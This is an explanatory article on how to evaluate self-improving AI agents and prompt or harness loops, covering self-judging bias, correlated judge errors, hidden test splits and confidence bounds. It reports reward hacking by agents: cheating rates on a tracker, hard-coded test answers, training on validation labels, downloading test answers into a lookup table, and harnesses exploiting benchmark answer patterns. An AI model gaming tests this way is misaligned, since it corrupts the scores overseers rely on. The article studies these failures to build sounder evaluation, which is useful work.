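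The AI security startup Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

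Even low cheating rates may matter in a long-running loop. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as recommending a rate "very close to 0%" because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent would cheat about eight times in 1,000 opportunities, and a rule that keeps the highest visible score could select those attempts.

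These rates cover more than fitted code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes agents that hard-code solutions to tests and agents that hack the tests themselves. A low cheating rate is also weak evidence that a model's changes will carry over to new cases, because a model that never cheats can still write a database whose commands work only one at a time.

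## Why a system that judges its own work misses its own errors

A model can approve its own bad work even without trying to cheat, because it may lack the knowledge to detect the errors.

Suppose the appliance shop's engineers stop asking an employee for the right outcome of each request and have the model behind the support agent grade the agent's decisions instead. The model mistakenly applies the refund window without exceptions, so it refuses refunds to customers whose goods arrived broken and then marks those refusals correct.

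### What hidden cases leave unchanged

Suppose the agent handles 100 requests and gets 30 wrong, so its true accuracy is 70%. An independent checker who catches 80% of errors finds 24 and misses 6. The model judging its own work catches only 30%, so it finds 9 and misses 21. If both approve every correct decision, the measured accuracy is 76% with the independent checker and 91% with the model judging itself.

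The engineers suspect overfitting, so they collect 100 fresh requests that the proposer has never seen. The agent again gets 30 wrong, and the self-judge again approves 21 of those. The score is 91% on both the visible and the hidden requests. The engineers can rightly conclude that the agent has not overfitted, but both scores are still 21 points too high because holding out cases does not make the grader independent of the proposer.

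The self-judge also distorts comparisons between candidates. If a is the true accuracy and m is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, the reported score is

a + (1 − a)·m.

With a = 0.70 and m = 0.70, this gives a score of 91%. A candidate that raises the true accuracy to 80% scores 94%, so a real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 3, which chance could easily hide. The independent checker, with m = 0.20, would have reported a gain of 8. Another candidate could also score 94% without fixing anything, by explaining its refusals more persuasively so that the judge approves 80% of the wrong ones. If m were the same for every candidate, the most accurate one would still score highest, but a proposer can change m as well as a, and a higher m can raise the score just as much on hidden requests.

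Researchers give several reasons why a system approves too much of its own work. *Self-preference* is a tendency to rate one's own answers above equally good answers from others. *Correlated error* means the judge accepts a mistake because it would have made the same one. When the judge's verdicts are used for training or selection, either can cause *drift*, in which the system moves towards whatever the judge approves.

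### Preference for one's own answers

Self-preference is hard to measure because a good model should often prefer its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier studies for simply comparing the scores a judge gives itself with those it gives others, because this mixes bias with real differences in quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written each one. The paper measured a model's bias as the number of places higher it ranked its own answer than the other seven models did on average. All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

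A model's bias toward its own answers has to be measured against other judges' rankings, because a good answer may deserve its high rank. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also usually put it first, and its measured bias was 0.97 places. The weaker Qwen models rarely ranked themselves near the top, yet they still placed their answers higher than the other judges did.

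Hiding the authors' names does little to reduce the bias. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, perhaps the style or the kind of evidence. The researchers had not finished a comparison with physicians' rankings, so these results show how far judges disagree about an answer but not whose ranking is right.

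Running a program's tests shows whether a model judged the program correctly. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to approve a failed test when the program was its own as when an unrelated model had written it. The ratio sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly and seldom made this mistake. Its own failures may also have been harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 among programs of similar difficulty. Eight of the other eleven models had ratios between 1 and about 2, one had a ratio of 6, and two were slightly harsher on themselves than on others.

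These results do not apply directly to a self-improvement loop, where the same model often produces the answers under both the incumbent and the candidate. A general preference for its own answers then raises both scores and largely cancels out. This preference matters more when the incumbent is someone else's work, such as when a model compares a prompt written by the shop's staff with its own rewrite. The form of the question also matters in that case. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they checked one answer against a list of criteria.

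Where the work appears in a conversation can also make a judge more lenient. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models assess the correctness or risk of actions taken by coding and other tool-using agents. The models missed more bad actions when they had produced the action earlier in the same conversation than when they saw it in a new one. Telling a model that the action was its own did not have this effect. Developers can therefore remove some of the leniency by grading in a fresh conversation, but this gives the judge no new knowledge.

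### Mistakes that judges share

Correlated error does not cancel out between candidates in the same way, because a candidate can replace a mistake the judge detects with one it misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

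The researchers then used the strongest model from each company as a judge, with its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. A model graded against its own answers would score 100%. The judges also underrated models that were more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong. In a self-improvement loop, a candidate that had learned to answer questions the judge gets wrong would lose points for those correct answers.

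A judge from another company can still be biased toward models similar to itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges' verdicts on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Leaving the judge's own model out of a ranking therefore does not remove the bias.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is roughly

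k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Three judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 here.

Kohli (2026) found the same problem in a larger panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. However, the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Those people were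 deeply divided on some items, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

This objection applies less to exam questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got the same question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

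Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent but does not necessarily make the verdict more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, creating a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that panels reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

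A more reliable approach is to measure the judge's errors against some answers that people or a fixed program have checked. If the shop's employee rechecks 50 of the 91 decisions that the self-judge approved, she should find about 11 or 12 errors, enough to show that the 91% is far too high. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each pairing of a model with a judge. A loop therefore needs new checks as its candidates change, since a judge that missed 70% of the incumbent's errors may miss more of the candidate's.

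### When the verdict becomes the training signal

A loop that trains a system on a biased judge's verdicts can make the system worse, while using the judge only to report a score leaves the system unchanged.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the training rewarded every solution that reached the most common answer. This method judges solutions by how often the model agrees with itself, on the assumption that it reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

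On two of the three training sets, the method did about as well as training on the true answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on separate test problems. On the third, which had about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose for some 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text, followed by the same final answer to every problem. Because the reward depended on agreement among 32 answers, identical answers earned the highest possible reward.

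The problem can start long before such a collapse. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, and the model answers 12 half the time, 15 in 30% of attempts and something else in the rest. The most common answer among 32 attempts will usually be 12, so training makes 12 more likely. As this continues, agreement rises from 50% towards 100% while accuracy falls from 30% towards zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general result that rewarding the majority answer drives the model towards the answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. On problems where that answer is right, the same training helps, which may be why the method works well at first.

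The researchers saw the collapse because they had true answers to the test problems. If they had graded fresh problems by the model's agreement with itself, they would have missed it, because its answers would have agreed with each other on those too. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Researchers still disagree about when training without known answers works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

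### When checking is easier than producing

One argument for self-judging is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Solving a Sudoku may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. A model might therefore recognise good work that it produces only occasionally.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity they call the *generation-verification gap*. It is the average quality of a model's answers after a judge has filtered them, minus their average quality before. When every answer is either right or wrong, the gap is the share of approved answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If the judge approves a share t of right answers and m of wrong ones, this comes to

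a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·m) − a.

The gap is positive whenever t is larger than m, so filtering helps as long as the judge approves right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The shop's self-judge meets this condition. Of the 91 decisions it approves, 70 (77%) are right, which is 7 points better than without filtering. The independent checker approves 76, of which 92% are right, a gain of 22 points. A self-judge can therefore help discard bad answers even though its score badly overstates how good the remaining ones are.

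The size of the gap depends on the task. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point for models of every size tested. A model that doesn't know a fact has no procedure for checking it. Sudoku solutions can be checked by a procedure, but the model must be able to follow it. On four-by-four puzzles, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters solved 9%, and filtering its answers by its own judgment added 17 points. Three smaller models from the same series gained nothing. These models are now old, and current ones can check far harder problems, but getting better at checking puzzles doesn't give a model the facts it lacks.

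The gap also tends to disappear with use. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The shop's example suggests why. The first round of filtering removes the 9 errors the self-judge can detect and leaves the 21 it cannot, so a second round removes nothing if it judges the same way again. In the experiment, the models also gave less varied answers after each round, and the researchers suspect that the models were settling on wrong answers to some questions.

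*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured nearly the same quantity for 37 models on nine kinds of task. Filtering helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when the judge came from a different model family. It helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions of fact. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve their own wrong answers, perhaps because they could not detect the errors they still made. Another, less worrying explanation for the small gains is that the strongest models already checked their work while solving a problem, which left little for a separate check by the same model to find. These models checked their work in 73% to 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for older families.

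### Harness evolution with and without an outside grader

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can improve its own harness with only its own judgment to guide it. The study ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model started with a minimal harness and revised it in several rounds after reading records of its earlier attempts.

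The researchers compared this with simpler ways to use the same five attempts per task. In parallel sampling, the model made five separate attempts with the original harness. In sequential refinement, it made five attempts in a row, reading a summary of the previous attempt before each new one. Without tests, the model itself chose the best of its parallel attempts, while the other methods used the last answer or the last harness. In the right-hand column, which shows results with tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

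| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |

Without tests, the revised harnesses scored on average 0.8 points lower than the original, a difference of less than one task that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, or about five tasks, while the other two models improved by 1.5 to 2 points. The experiment shows that the models' own diagnoses were a poor guide to revision. It does not show how well the models would have chosen between an old harness and a new one, because the loop always used the last harness.

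Self-judgment was useful in parallel sampling, which relied on it and improved all three models. Choosing among five finished solutions to one task seems to be easier than working out how to change a harness for 89 tasks. But the model's judgment soon limited further gains. When the researchers doubled the budget to ten attempts for Claude Opus 4.6, its score fell from 74.7% to 73.6% without tests, but rose from 84.8% to 88.7% when tests picked out the successful attempts. The additional attempts contained more correct solutions, but the model could not reliably find them.

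Tests also made harness evolution look much better, mainly because it had five attempts at each task. The average single attempt succeeded 69.7% of the time, only 2.1 points above the original harness. Making five attempts without changing the harness solved more tasks than harness evolution did.

For the third experiment, the researchers kept the tests but separated the tasks. The loop revised the harness on 45 tasks, the version to keep was chosen on 10 others, and the result was measured on 34 more. The original and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2% on those 34. Wang and colleagues see this as severe overfitting, and many of the edits they examined stored fixes for particular tasks. But the harness had improved little even on the tasks used to revise it, so there was little gain to lose on new ones. With only 10 tasks for choosing a version, each worth 10 points, luck must have strongly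 influenced the choice, and 34 test tasks are too few to rule out a small real gain. Correct grading on separate tasks can show that a harness has not improved much, but it cannot make the proposer write a better one.

The result may also reflect the benchmark. The researchers point out that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, so a better harness has little to add. Zhang and colleagues' Self-Harness reported much larger gains on an earlier version of the benchmark, but it tested other models and used its hidden tasks to help choose the edits.

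Harness evolution did much better on long games, where the agent had more to learn and got detailed feedback from the game. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, the score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. Letting the agent revise its harness as it played raised Claude Opus 4.8's average over 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were 13% and 8.5%.

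Many of the gains in the puzzle games came from small programs that the agents wrote to examine the screen. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had been misreading the size of the symbols it needed to compare. When it could revise only its notes, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it made one that compared the symbols exactly and finished all six levels in 256 actions. In both runs, a wrong move earned no credit even if the agent believed it was right. But the agent built each harness for the same game that was used to score it, so these gains may not carry over to other games.

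## What a hidden split guarantees, and how to build one

If the grader is correct and the search has not used the hidden cases, the number of hidden cases limits how far the measured score is likely to be from the true score.

Suppose the appliance shop's engineers finish a prompt and only then run it on the third pile of 100 requests, where it passes 64. This score is unbiased, or right on average. A single pile can still be lucky or unlucky, and a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits by how much. For n independent cases, each with a score between 0 and 1, the chance that the measured score Ŝ(H) misses the true score S(H) by ε or more is at most

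2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ŝ(H) − S(H)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. The margin is then 13.6 percentage points for 100 cases, 4.3 for 1,000 and 1.9 for 5,000. With the 100-case margin, the true pass rate of the shop's prompt could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 18,400 cases.

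The bound is conservative because it must hold for every possible pass rate, and scores vary most when the true rate is 50%. For a rate of 70% and 100 cases, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of only 9 points. Bertran and colleagues used a version of the bound that accounts for accuracy, which narrowed their margins by up to half.

An acceptance rule depends on the difference between two versions' pass rates, which is harder to measure than a single pass rate. On each request the difference can be −1, 0 or 1. This range is twice as wide as the range for one version, so the guaranteed margin doubles to 27 points for 100 requests. In practice, most requests have the same result under both prompts, so the difference varies much less than the bound allows.

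The margin does not depend on how the proposer found the candidate, how long the candidate is, or how many drafts came before it. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) uses this property to choose among programs written by a language model. The search runs on one set of tasks and ends with N frozen programs, which then compete on separate tasks. A standard form of the bound for N finalists replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2N/δ). With 20 finalists and 1,000 cases, the margin grows only from 4.3 to 5.8 points. If the final choice reused the search tasks, the guarantee would have to cover every program the proposer could have written.

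This simple bound holds only if all 20 finalists are frozen before any of them runs on the hidden cases. It no longer applies once their scores influence the next candidate, as they do in a loop with a gate set.

### What the guarantee assumes

A dataset that has already helped to choose the candidate no longer gives unbiased scores for it, even if it is called a test set. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) advises keeping fresh data "in a locker" until the final evaluation.

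The hidden cases must also be a random sample of the cases that matter. If the shop's engineers collected all their requests in June, the margin does not cover the weeks after Christmas, when many customers return gifts without a receipt.

An inaccurate grader is more dangerous because more cases make the result look more certain without making it more accurate. The shop's self-judge reported 91% when the true accuracy was 70%. On 5,000 requests, its score would be 91% with a margin of 1.9 points.

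*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) applies the same bound to a measure of how often a model agrees with reference preferences. It lists wrong labels, unrepresentative cases and contamination among the errors it does not control. Contamination means that the hidden cases were in the model's original training data, which a new split cannot undo. Bertran and colleagues suggest testing on data collected after the model's training ended.

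### Which cases go where

A random split works if the cases are unrelated, but the shop's requests may not be. A customer whose mixer arrived broken might write five times. If those messages land in different piles, the proposer can read two of them and write a rule that also passes the other three. The hidden score then rises even though the prompt is no better for other customers. The engineers should put each customer's messages in the same pile. For coding tasks, the group might be all the bugs from one project.

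Related cases also make a hidden set less informative than the same number of independent cases. If 100 hidden requests come from 20 customers who wrote five times each, and each customer's requests tend to pass or fail together, the set is closer to 20 independent cases than to 100. The engineers can then safely apply Hoeffding's inequality only to the 20 customer averages, which widens the margin from 13.6 points to 30.

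When cases arrive over time, the engineers can split by date, searching on requests from January to June and testing on those from July. This resembles real use, where the prompt must handle requests that arrive after it is finished. It also keeps most complaints about the same bad delivery on one side of the split.

With a date split, a gap can have causes other than overfitting, such as July's requests being harder. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of research agents, interprets a positive gap between validation and test improvements as overfitting. Comparing improvements is safer than comparing raw scores, because a difference in difficulty that affects the old and new versions equally cancels out. The shop can compare improvements too by running its old prompt on both sets.

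Whatever the method, the engineers should make the split once and keep it. If they redraw it every round, a request hidden in one round may be visible in the next, and after a few rounds the proposer will have read most of the requests. Candidates from different rounds will also be scored on different requests, so a worse prompt can outscore a better one because its requests were easier.

*Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a careful version of this procedure. Its splits share no questions, and a fixed random seed reproduces them. An audit checked that the test and training files did not overlap. The researchers used validation questions only to choose among saved versions of a model, fixed the other training settings in advance, and ran the test once. Four of their benchmarks together had 2,142 test questions, giving a margin of 2.9 points on overall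 accuracy if the questions are independent. The fifth had 230, with a margin of 9 points.

### Keeping labels and scoring out of reach

Telling an agent not to look at the answers is weak protection if it can open the folder they are in. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) has a separate category for runs in which an agent read hidden labels.

Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agent's workspace. When the agent submitted a model, it received a score or, in some experiments, learned only whether the model was the best so far. They found little overfitting in this setup. They then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks, they also made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better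 than the result on data the agent had never used. Agents had often trained their models on the validation examples.

Removing the labels from the workspace does not help if the agent can download them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their research agent, AIRA2, on 20 research tasks and beat the best published result on 11. They then read the code and found problems in five of those 11 solutions. For a task with questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, including its test answers, and built a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with the published record of 0.78.

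The evaluator should also compute the score outside the proposer's environment, because an honest agent can write a faulty scoring program. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent working on a Kaggle competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether they tied. The agent measured its error with a standard library function, where zero is a perfect score. Its code stored the true outcomes as words but gave the function a list of outcomes as numbers. Because nothing matched, the function returned zero for any predictions. A greedy loop would never replace that program, since no later candidate could beat a perfect score.

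### AIRA2's hidden evaluation

AIRA2, which Meta researchers published in March 2026, combines most of these precautions in what they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. The system writes machine-learning programs for Kaggle competitions. A controller keeps a collection of programs and gives one or two of the better ones to any free worker. Each worker, a language-model agent with its own graphics processor, revises or combines them and submits a new program. In the main experiments, eight workers spent 72 hours on each of 30 competitions, with three runs per competition.

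The researchers split each competition's labelled training data once, at random, and used the same split for every program and run:

- Agents could see 80% of the data and trained their models on it.
- The controller scored every program on another 10%, the search set, to decide which programs to develop further. Agents saw the scores but not the labels.
- The last 10%, the validation set, played no part until the search ended. The controller then used it to choose the program to submit.

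MLE-bench, the benchmark that the competitions came from, supplied the final test set. A separate software environment ran each submitted program and computed its scores, so agents never reported their own results. Under this arrangement, AIRA2 could not train on a fifth of its training data, even for the final submission. The competing systems in the paper could train on all of it.

To measure the benefit, the researchers ran a self-grading version in which agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. The table gives the average percentile rank, meaning the percentage of human leaderboard entries that a submission would have beaten.

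| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and fixed | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Reported by the agents | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Two more days of work raised the rank by 4.2 points with hidden evaluation, whereas the rank fell by half a point with self-reported scores. The paper describes the self-reporting version as getting worse over time, but the fall is far smaller than the standard error of about 4 points, so "stalled" is a better description.

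The paper's text, citing a graph, gives the benefit of hidden evaluation as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, while the averages in the table give 15.0 and 19.7. The paper does not explain the difference, but one of them may average over all runs and the other over competitions. These averages would differ if some competitions had extra runs, which the medal rates suggest is probably the case. Three runs of 30 competitions make 90 runs, and the full system's medal rates fit that number. The self-reporting version's rates fit 101 runs instead (for example, its 46.5% at 24 hours is 47 out of 101). With either pair of numbers, the benefit is large and grows with time.

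The medal results also suggest that self-reporting does serious harm in a minority of runs rather than slight harm in all of them. After 24 hours, the two versions won gold almost equally often, in 32.2% and 30.7% of runs, despite the 15-point difference in average rank. If every run had done slightly worse, the gold rate should have dropped too. A run could go badly wrong if, for example, a faulty scoring program made a poor solution look perfect.

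### Noise or memorisation

Toledo and colleagues found that their agents would have won more medals if they had chosen submissions by test score, and attributed the shortfall to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the cause was noise from inconsistent scoring. When each program comes with its own validation split, the program with the easiest split can win. Likewise, the shop could choose a prompt because it was tested on the easiest batch of requests.

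Their evidence comes from the search set, on which the agents spent 72 hours trying to raise their scores. Test results kept improving when the researchers chose programs by search score, and choosing by validation score made little difference. If the programs had become fitted to the search set's particular examples, choosing by search score should have given worse and worse test results, and choosing by score on the untouched validation set should have given clearly better ones. The remaining shortfall against choosing by test score was about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

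This is good evidence that AIRA2's search did not overfit enough to pick worse programs, but weaker evidence that the search scores were accurate. If overfitting had inflated the search scores of all the leading programs by 3 points, the same program would still have ranked first on both sets.

The argument is weakest where it explains the earlier systems. Agents in those systems could see all their validation labels, while AIRA2's agents could not see the search labels and so had little opportunity to memorise them. The absence of memorisation in AIRA2 may simply mean that hiding the labels worked. Bertran and colleagues' agents did train on validation examples when they had access to them, although only under strong pressure to raise the score.

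The comparison between the two versions of AIRA2 cannot settle the question either, because they differed in several ways. The full system hid the labels, fixed the split, scored programs outside the agents' control and kept a separate set for the final choice. The separate set seems to have contributed little, since selecting by score on the search set gave almost equally good programs. Any of the other changes could account for most of the benefit. Testing a version with a fixed split and outside scoring, but with labels the agents could read, would help to separate the effects of noise and memorisation.

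Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested some of these changes separately. They ran independent agent sessions on 29 Kaggle competitions, with 12 hours for each competition, and submitted the program with the best validation score. They compared its percentile rank with that of the program with the best test score.

| Arrangement | Submitted program | Best program on the test | Shortfall |
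|---|---|---|---|
| Each session makes its own split | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Same, with strict guidelines on validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Fixed split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| Sessions start from a shared workspace | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

In the last arrangement, one session first built a simple solution with a sound validation split, and all later sessions started from its files. This reduced the shortfall the most, and Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that it did so by making the scores comparable. If they are right, the result would support the noise explanation, since the agents could still read the labels. However, the experiment was too small to distinguish most of the arrangements reliably.

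The hidden split result fits that hypothesis poorly, because the split also scored all programs on the same cases, yet the shortfall fell by only about one point. Another possibility is that sessions with a common starting point wrote similar programs, so choosing the wrong one made less difference. This would also explain why their best program was worse than the best one in the other arrangements.

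None of the changes clearly improved the submitted program, and both the hidden split and the shared workspace gave slightly lower ranks than letting each session make its own split. A smaller shortfall alone therefore doesn't show that an evaluation method helps. The hidden split left less data for training, which may have offset any benefit from better choices. In AIRA2, by contrast, the benefit far outweighed the loss of training data. One difference is that AIRA2 used the scores throughout the search to decide which programs to develop, so a bad score could misdirect the rest of the search. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiment, the sessions did not build on each other's results, so a bad score could affect only the final choice.

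The two teams also disagree about how practical hidden splits are. Brilliantov and colleagues treat theirs as an ideal that real systems cannot use, because a person has to write the splitting procedure for each competition. Hambardzumyan and colleagues consider this a one-time effort and expect agents to prepare their own splits in future. That would save labour, but to keep the labels hidden from the agent doing the search, another agent or a fixed program would have to make the split.

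Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more compute. Their experiments may have been too short to reveal it. They estimate that an agent with one graphics processor can test 1 to 20 programs a day on the most demanding competitions. Eight workers increase this roughly eightfold, or to about 24 to 480 programs over 72 hours. A loop that edits prompts can test thousands of candidates in the same time, often on far fewer cases than a Kaggle competition provides.

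## How different the hidden cases should be from the visible ones

A random split shows how a system will do on more cases from the same pool, but it is a much weaker guide to cases from anywhere else. Hidden cases can come from three distances:

- *Other tests of the same task.* The program stays the same, and the hidden tests try new inputs or combinations of features, as in SpecBench. They catch stored answers and code that handles only the tested inputs, but not a system that has improved at this one task and no other.
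- *Other tasks from the same benchmark.* These catch advice that helps only with particular tasks, such as the appliance shop's line about kettle lids. The 34 unseen command-line tasks on which Wang and colleagues found no gain were at this distance.
- *Other benchmarks*, with different instructions, formats and graders. These catch habits that help throughout one benchmark and nowhere else.

### What a near split lets through

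Suppose all 300 of the shop's requests came through a web form on which customers tick a reason, such as "arrived broken" or "changed my mind". The ticked reason nearly always predicts the right outcome, so the proposer rewrites the agent's prompt to rely on it. The new prompt does well on all three piles, because every request in them has a ticked reason. Nothing has leaked, and the final test is a fair sample of form requests. But the agent will do much worse when the shop starts answering emails, which have no boxes to tick.

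Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found a shortcut in LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 visible questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option saying this was the right answer all 21 times. Three systems for evolving harnesses discovered the pattern, and one of them, Meta-Harness, wrote code that searched for the wording and chose that option. With that code, a very small Qwen model answered 75 of 124 hidden questions correctly. It got all 53 questions with such an option right, but only 22 of the other 71. Testing on the hidden questions could not expose the shortcut because they had the same pattern.

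In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, the hidden games included types of task that the researchers had kept out of the visible set. The evolved harnesses still scored almost perfectly. For the two smallest models, Meta-Harness had written a program that played the game by fixed rules, using a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are, and never called the language model. Ding and colleagues suspect that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, had already learned about the benchmark in training, in which case the withheld types of task were not new to it.

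To estimate how much of a gain comes from such tricks, they disable the shortcuts they can find in the evolved harness and measure how far the score falls. They also give the original harness as much computing as the evolved one uses. In 21 experiments with a significant gain on visible tasks, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. The rest is an upper limit on general improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed. The estimate also depends on what an AI auditor and a human reviewer count as a shortcut. For example, knowing that tomatoes are often on the countertop could count as one, although it is useful in real kitchens too.

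In 10 of 16 experiments, choosing the harness by its score on hidden validation tasks from the same benchmark led to a higher final test score than choosing it by its score on the visible tasks. In the other 6, it led to a lower one.

### RRSI and the legal benchmark

Xia and colleagues tested the same harnesses on hidden tasks similar to the visible ones and on tasks that differed more. They used five methods to improve the same starting harness on the 120 visible tasks of Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark. In each task, the agent gets a folder of documents and must produce a finished piece of legal work, which a language model grades against 20 to 100 separate criteria. The researchers then ran the final harnesses on the 40 hidden legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of office work. JobBench has its own weighted grading scheme. In GDPval, three models judge whether the agent's work is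 better than a human expert's. APEX-Agents puts the agent in a simulated workplace with mail and a calendar, and gives credit only if the work meets the task's whole rubric.

| Harness | Visible legal tasks | Hidden legal tasks | Three other benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
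| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Results on the hidden legal tasks alone give no reason to prefer RRSI over the four earlier methods. All five evolved harnesses beat the starting harness on those tasks by 1.6 to 2.3 points, and the differences between them are well within the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for RRSI's gain runs from 0.9 to 3.8 points. On the other benchmarks, RRSI gains 3.9 points, while the four earlier methods end between 1.7 points below the starting harness and 0.9 above it.

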